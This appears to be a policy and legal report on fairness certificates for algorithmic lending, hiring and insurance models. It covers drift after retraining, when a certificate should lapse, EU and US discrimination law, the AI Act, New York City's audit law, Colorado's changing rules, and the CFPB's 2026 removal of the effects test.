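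The model still approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay, so it still satisfies equal opportunity. A certificate for that measure would remain valid after this kind of change but is hard to verify. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites mathematical results showing limits on how well anyone can monitor a model without knowing the true outcomes.

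Property tax in Cook County, Illinois, is a real example of drift. The county revalues a third of its territory each year, so a home's assessed value stays fixed for three years while market prices move. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) measured how much more heavily the county assessed cheap homes than expensive ones, relative to their sale prices. In the southern suburbs in 2017, the ratio of assessed value to sale price was 0.46% lower for every 1% increase in price. This figure shrank to 0.38% before the county changed any valuations, because prices were rising fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods.

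The county then introduced a machine-learning model in one area after another. In Chicago in 2021, the model removed about half of the unfairness to owners of cheaper homes, but in the suburbs over the next two years it had no detectable effect. Someone who audited only one of these areas would have attributed to the model effects that the market partly caused.

Drift also occurs in medicine. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery at American veterans' hospitals. They then tested the models every quarter for ten years. The differences in performance by race and sex changed over time, whether or not the researchers updated the models.

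### What retraining does to a certificate

Davis and colleagues found that regular retraining did not consistently keep models fair. They updated each model when its predictions became less reliable for patients as a whole, which happened two to six times per model. Some updates narrowed the differences between groups, some widened them and some had no effect. A lender that retrains to keep its default rate down should not expect the approval gap between groups to stay the same.

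Couteau and colleagues conclude that any change to the model requires a new certificate. A less demanding alternative would be to test the old and new models on the same people and check that the gap has not grown. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows how such a comparison can go wrong.

In one of their examples, the original model has no gap and the updated one has a 5-point gap. The auditor has 500 records from one group and 2,000 from the other. By chance, the original model appears to have a gap of about 2 points, since a random difference in either direction counts as a gap. The measured increase is therefore only 3 points on average. Averaging ten such audits makes the estimate steadier, but it remains about 2 points too low.

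The verdict can also depend on the statistical method, so a provider should not be free to choose the method after seeing the data. In 2,000 simulated audits, switching from one standard way of calculating a 95% interval to another raised the number of correct verdicts from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong verdicts from 3 to 43. Of those 43, 13 declared that updating had reduced the gap.

Ceross and Zhu recommend deciding beforehand how large a change matters, using fresh records that played no part in training, and reporting the rates for each group. A gap can shrink simply because the model has become worse for the group that was better off.

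The regulator could also approve some updates in advance. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study an auditor who knows the family of models a provider may switch to and identifies those with the same approval gap as the current model. They prove that the auditor can do this for any finite family, but not for every infinite one.

For example, the lender could seal ten versions of its model with different cutoffs, and the auditor could test them all on the same sample. The sample would need only about 28% more people than a test of one version to keep the total chance of error the same. The lender could then switch between the versions that passed without a new audit. This would not cover a model trained on next year's data, because the lender can't seal a model before training it.

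### When a certificate should lapse

Current rules mostly tie a new check to the calendar or to a change in the system. Liu compares several of them.

| Rule | When a new check is due |
|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Every year |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | At deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change |
| EU AI Act | After a substantial change |
| A 2024 settlement with SafeRent, a tenant-screening company | Before the company uses any new score |
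| Meta's housing settlement | Every four months until June 2026 |

Colorado will drop the assessments on January 1, 2027, when a law signed in May 2026 replaces its 2024 act. The EU requires providers to collect performance data throughout a system's life but does not specify what should prompt a review. Liu argues that a new audit should be due when different parts of the market start to diverge, rather than on a fixed schedule.

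This is sensible for house prices, which anyone can observe, but it is harder when the regulator can't see group membership. Suppose the share of group A's applicants who live in district X rises from 80% to 90%, while group B's falls from 30% to 20%. The lender still receives 1,100 applications from X and 900 from Y, and it still approves 70% of those from X and 40% of those from Y. Nothing in its records has changed, but the gap between the two groups' approval rates has grown from 15 points to 21.

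Automatic alarms can miss a problem even when group labels are available. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested an alarm that adds up how far a model's unfairness exceeds a limit of 0.1. In 21 tests with simulated drift, the alarm flagged nine models almost immediately because they were over the limit from the start, and five more during the drift. It never flagged the other seven. In one of those seven, unfairness rose from 0.01 to nearly 0.13 but did not stay above the limit long enough to trigger the alarm. The researchers chose the size of each drift, so these counts do not show how often real models drift.

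A certificate should therefore lapse as soon as the lender changes the model, its inputs or its cutoff, unless the auditor approved the new version in advance. It should also lapse if the mix of applicants or the approval rates move outside stated ranges. The regulator can monitor both without group labels, but some drift can't be detected without those labels, so the certificate also needs a fixed expiry date. A model whose gap is far below the limit could reasonably have a longer term than one that barely passed.

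Renewing a certificate will often mean collecting the labels again, because old labels would not describe new applicants and a European lender may have had to delete them. If a large lender's applicants supply encrypted answers as they apply, the regulator can recalculate the gap every few months instead of guessing how long a certificate stays valid.

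## What a certificate is worth in discrimination law

Suppose the example lender holds a current certificate for the model it actually uses, and a rejected applicant from group B sues for indirect discrimination. The lender would like to argue:

1. A fairness measure and a threshold can express the legal standard.
2. The certificate shows that the model meets the threshold.
3. The model therefore complies with the law.

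The methods described earlier can supply good evidence that a model meets a threshold, but European and American courts generally don't treat the threshold as the legal standard. A certificate can still help either side in a dispute.

### Why European law has no pass mark

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reviewed the case law of the EU's Court of Justice in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They found that judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be and what evidence to accept. The court has used phrases such as "considerably smaller percentage" but has never set a general numerical threshold.

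A British case from 1999 concerned a rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The Court of Justice doubted that this difference was large enough, but added that a smaller one could count if it persisted for years. The House of Lords then decided by three votes to two that the persistent difference was enough, but held that the government had justified the rule. The ratio of the two rates was 0.89, so the rule would have comfortably passed a certification threshold of 0.8.

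The court went further on race in 2015, when it considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district. The court held that a "particular disadvantage" under the race directive doesn't have to be especially serious. That makes it hard to defend any threshold as the point where racial discrimination begins.

The choice of comparison can matter more than the threshold. Wachter and colleagues propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. Within each set of applicants who are alike in some relevant way, an auditor subtracts a group's share of the approved applicants from its share of the rejected ones.

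Group B makes up 59% of the example lender's rejected applicants and 43% of its approved ones, a disparity of 15 points. But group B makes up 27% of both rejected and approved applicants in district X, and 78% of both in district Y, so the disparity is zero if the auditor separates applicants by district. In court, the lender and the applicant would dispute whether the district is a legitimate reason to treat people differently. Wachter and colleagues offer the measure as a common starting point for evidence and leave that decision to judges.

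Even a large disparity is lawful if the lender can justify using the district, for example as a necessary way to limit defaults. A certificate about approval rates contains no evidence on that point.

### Business need and alternatives in American law

In American law, a disparity normally starts an inquiry. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the "effects test" that applied to all credit until July 2026. The test made an exception for a policy that met a business need if no less unequal policy could reasonably meet that need equally well. Employment and housing law have similar tests.

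Suppose the regulator's limit is 20 points, so the lender's 15-point gap passes. The applicant could still win under the effects test if another model, using repayment history instead of the district, had the same default rate and a 6-point gap. A model with a 25-point gap would fail the regulator's limit but might be lawful if nobody could find a workable alternative.

An auditor could get closer to the legal test by comparing several models on both their approval gaps and their default rates. Zero-knowledge proofs would allow this comparison without the lender publishing the models. But a court would still have to decide how much extra risk or cost the lender should accept to reduce the gap.

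An employer may be liable for one step of a selection process even if the overall result is good. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), state employees had to pass a written test to be considered for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the final figures were no defence to a claim about the test. A certificate based only on promotion rates would have missed the disparity in test results.

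A model can also pass because of direct discrimination. The 2024 version of OATH narrows the gap by giving each group its own cutoff score. An American employer that did this by race would violate the Civil Rights Act of 1991, even if the resulting selection rates were equal.

### Using a certificate as evidence or as a trigger

Defenders of certificates can reply that a certificate can be useful without settling liability. In Europe, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. A failed audit could help the claimant establish those facts, and a well-designed certificate could help the lender show that it did not discriminate. The certificate's weight would depend on who chose the measure, the groups and the audit set. A claimant's lawyers would also want to check groups and measures the lender had not chosen, but they cannot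 do so with a proof that reveals only that the model passed.

A regulator can instead use a threshold to decide which models deserve a closer look. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, circulated in 2023, set out such a procedure for life insurers that use outside data such as credit histories:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race from their name and address, using BIFSG.
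2. It compares approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with those for White applicants. It may allow for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and amount of cover.
3. If a difference is statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points, it analyses its approval decisions twice, with and without estimated race.
4. If the weight of any outside variable changes between the two versions, the insurer must treat that variable as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

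The 5-point trigger is a sensible use of an imperfect estimate, because crossing it leads only to more testing. The last step is much less convincing. The example lender's 15-point gap would trigger the testing, but the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each district, so adding group membership would not change the weight on district. The procedure would clear district as a variable even though it causes the whole gap.

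The step catches a variable that is partly standing in for race. In the earlier version of the example, the lender favoured group A within each district, so the district's weight would change. But the draft set no minimum size for that change, and in real data weights nearly always shift a little by chance. So insurers might have had to remove harmless variables while keeping one like the lender's district.

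### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires its own kind of certificate, a conformity assessment, to check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before the provider puts it into use. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment, the provider does this assessment itself. The European Parliament and Council confirm in their 2026 regulation that biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are currently the only listed use for which outside assessors can be appointed.

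In its self-assessment, the provider checks that its quality management system and the model's technical documentation meet the Act's requirements, and that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. If it passes these checks, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking used on European products, and registers the system in an EU database. A lender that built its own model would do all of this itself, although its financial supervisor could inspect the work later.

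The provider must look for bias, take appropriate measures against it, and describe in the technical documentation how it measured potentially discriminatory effects. But the Act does not specify a metric or a threshold. The example lender could choose equal opportunity instead of the approval gap, and its declaration would not have to state a threshold for either.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting one, prEN 18283, on managing bias. If the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. That presumption applies to the AI Act but not to the equality directives, so a lender with a CE marking could still lose a discrimination case.

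The standards are late. The Parliament and Council cited this and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. They also want the Commission to ensure the supporting standards and guidance are ready in time.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, a system on the market before December 2, 2027 has to comply with the rules only if its provider substantially modifies it after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.) This gives a lender a reason to introduce its model in November 2027 and then leave the design alone. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a substantial modification, but even modest retraining can change the approval gap.

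### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit and a public result, and the AI Act requires neither for hiring models. The summary that employers publish gives an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates this ratio the same way as the four-fifths ratio.

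If the tool only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can hide a large disparity among the candidates an employer wants. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 520 from group A and 480 from group B are above the median. The published ratio of these shares is 0.92. But if the employer interviews the 100 highest scorers and 70 of them are from group A, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43.

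Many candidates decline to state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. Under the city's guidance, employers may not fill the gaps by estimating race from names and addresses. If an employer has too little data for a meaningful audit, the auditor can use test data and explain where it came from. These rules avoid errors from estimation but not errors from missing answers. In the earlier lending example, a true ratio of 0.77 appeared to be 0.88 when rejected applicants were less willing to answer.

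Compliance appears to be poor but is hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices telling candidates about the tools. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or outweigh it, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or has no covered tool. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

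For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other people working with the law. They report that most companies considered their tools exempt, and that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem is, but the results fit the small number of audits the students found.

New York State's Comptroller reached a similar conclusion in December 2025, after reviewing the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city agency had found only one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling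 of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's reviews. A newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their tools nor posted audits.

The law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio, and publishing an audit doesn't protect the employer from a discrimination claim. But a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate's lawyer. An employer that expects a poor result therefore has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, so the tools with published audits may have better ratios than hiring tools in general.

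### Colorado's missing insurance tests

Colorado never adopted the insurance tests it drafted in 2023, but the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to have procedures for finding and correcting racial discrimination in their use of outside data and algorithms. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the rule, which originally covered only life insurers, has also applied to car and health insurers since October 15, 2025.

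The rule refers to discrimination that insurers detect through the Division's testing requirements, but those requirements don't exist yet. The Division therefore told insurers in 2024 that their annual reports need not describe such tests. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* says the Division reissued this waiver on June 10, 2026, to last for each type of insurance until it adopts a testing rule. Insurers must still follow the rest of the regulation.

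Colorado has also stepped back from bias testing in its general AI law. The 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company that followed the act's procedures, including impact assessments, would have gained a legal presumption that it had done so. This presumption is about as close as any of these laws came to giving a certificate legal weight. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the act in April 2026, before it took effect.

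The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. A lender must tell applicants that it uses an automated system and, within 30 days of refusing them, explain the system's role. Applicants can ask the lender to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person review the decision. The law does not require lenders to test for bias, and complying with it is not a defence to a discrimination claim. Insurers covered by the state's insurance algorithm statute count as compliant in their insurance business, even though the tests planned under that statute are not in place.

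Certificates could still be useful to companies in Colorado. The state's new act divides responsibility between the developer and the company using the system, according to fault, if an automated decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination law. It also voids contracts that would make one of them pay for discrimination the other caused. A lender that buys a model therefore can't simply transfer the risk to the seller, and both have a reason to keep evidence of what they tested.

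The details of the rules are not final. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that companies will have little time between the final rules and January 1. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber wants a binding delay of at least twelve months.

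California's rules on automated decisions start the same day and give fairness evidence a clearer use. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that businesses must generally let people opt out of a fully automated decision or appeal to a human. An employer is exempt if it uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A certificate could help an employer claim that exemption, but it would not prove that the tool predicts job performance.

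### The end of the federal effects test for credit

The CFPB's removal of the effects test from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026, is the largest recent change to the value of a lending certificate. A neutral criterion can still be illegal if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy to intentionally favour or harm a group.

For the example lender, this makes the 15-point gap much less important under federal credit law. An applicant would have to show that the lender used the district because of whom it would exclude, and a certificate about the gap provides little evidence of that. It would be more useful to test whether the lender treats otherwise identical members of A and B alike, or to examine why it chose the district.

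The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, which could previously cover a lender's choice of branch locations and advertising areas but now covers only spoken or written statements and images. Certificates also miss such choices, because they normally cover only people who apply. If the lender stopped marketing in district Y and received no applications from there, all its applicants would come from X, where it approves 70% of each group. The gap in approval rates would fall from 15 points to zero, but the number of group B members with loans would fall from 490 to 210.

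Federal demand for certificates will probably fall. A lender already risks losing the self-test privilege if it publishes its results, and it now has less to gain from publishing them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also protects lenders that rely in good faith on an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. This protection should reduce lenders' risk from decisions they make while the rule is in force, at least under that act.

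Other laws preserve some of the demand. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and home improvement loans, because the Supreme Court read the act that way in 2015. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot overrule the court. Applicants for car loans, credit cards and personal loans may be able to bring such claims under state law. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's guide, gives New York and Illinois as examples. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders about state law on the day the CFPB published its rule.

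A national lender therefore still has good reason to measure its gaps, while one that makes only car loans in a state with weaker law may not. Applicants can also bring disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and ask the court to reject the CFPB's reading of it. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law.

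The CFPB defends its rule mainly on the text of the act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The bureau reads those words as covering a lender's reasons, not the effects of its decisions, and objects that earlier regulators relied on congressional reports instead of the text. It also argues that fear of disparate-impact claims could push lenders to balance their lending by race, which might be unconstitutional.

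NCLC replies that Congress modelled the act on employment law that already included the effects test. Regulators had accepted the test since 1977, and Congress amended the act several times without removing it. NCLC also argues that "on the basis of" supports claims about effects. It says the Supreme Court interpreted the same language in Griggs v. Duke Power, a 1971 employment case that allowed such claims.

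The CFPB has the stronger argument on wording alone. In its 2015 housing decision, the Supreme Court relied heavily on a phrase in the Fair Housing Act, "otherwise make unavailable", which refers to the effect of an action and has no clear equivalent in the credit act. But the Court also gave weight to the law's purpose and to what Congress had accepted over the years, and the critics have a strong case on those points. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit.

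Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, D.C., arguing that the rule conflicts with the act and that the CFPB adopted it without proper process. The agency allowed only 32 days for comments, received more than 60,000, and then issued a largely unchanged final rule. The suit also disputes the acting director's authority. It does not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues.

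Rouzer describes the October suit in Massachusetts, brought by the National Urban League and an association of community development groups. It challenges the removal of the effects test, the narrower ban on discouragement, and new limits on loan programmes for disadvantaged groups. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal fight as ongoing in late October.

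The grounds for any ruling will matter to lenders. If a court strikes down the rule only because of how the CFPB made it, the effects test could return to Regulation B, but the agency could start again with a longer comment period. If a court decides that the act itself covers disparate impact, the CFPB could not remove that liability with another rule, and lenders would again need to justify large gaps in every kind of credit.
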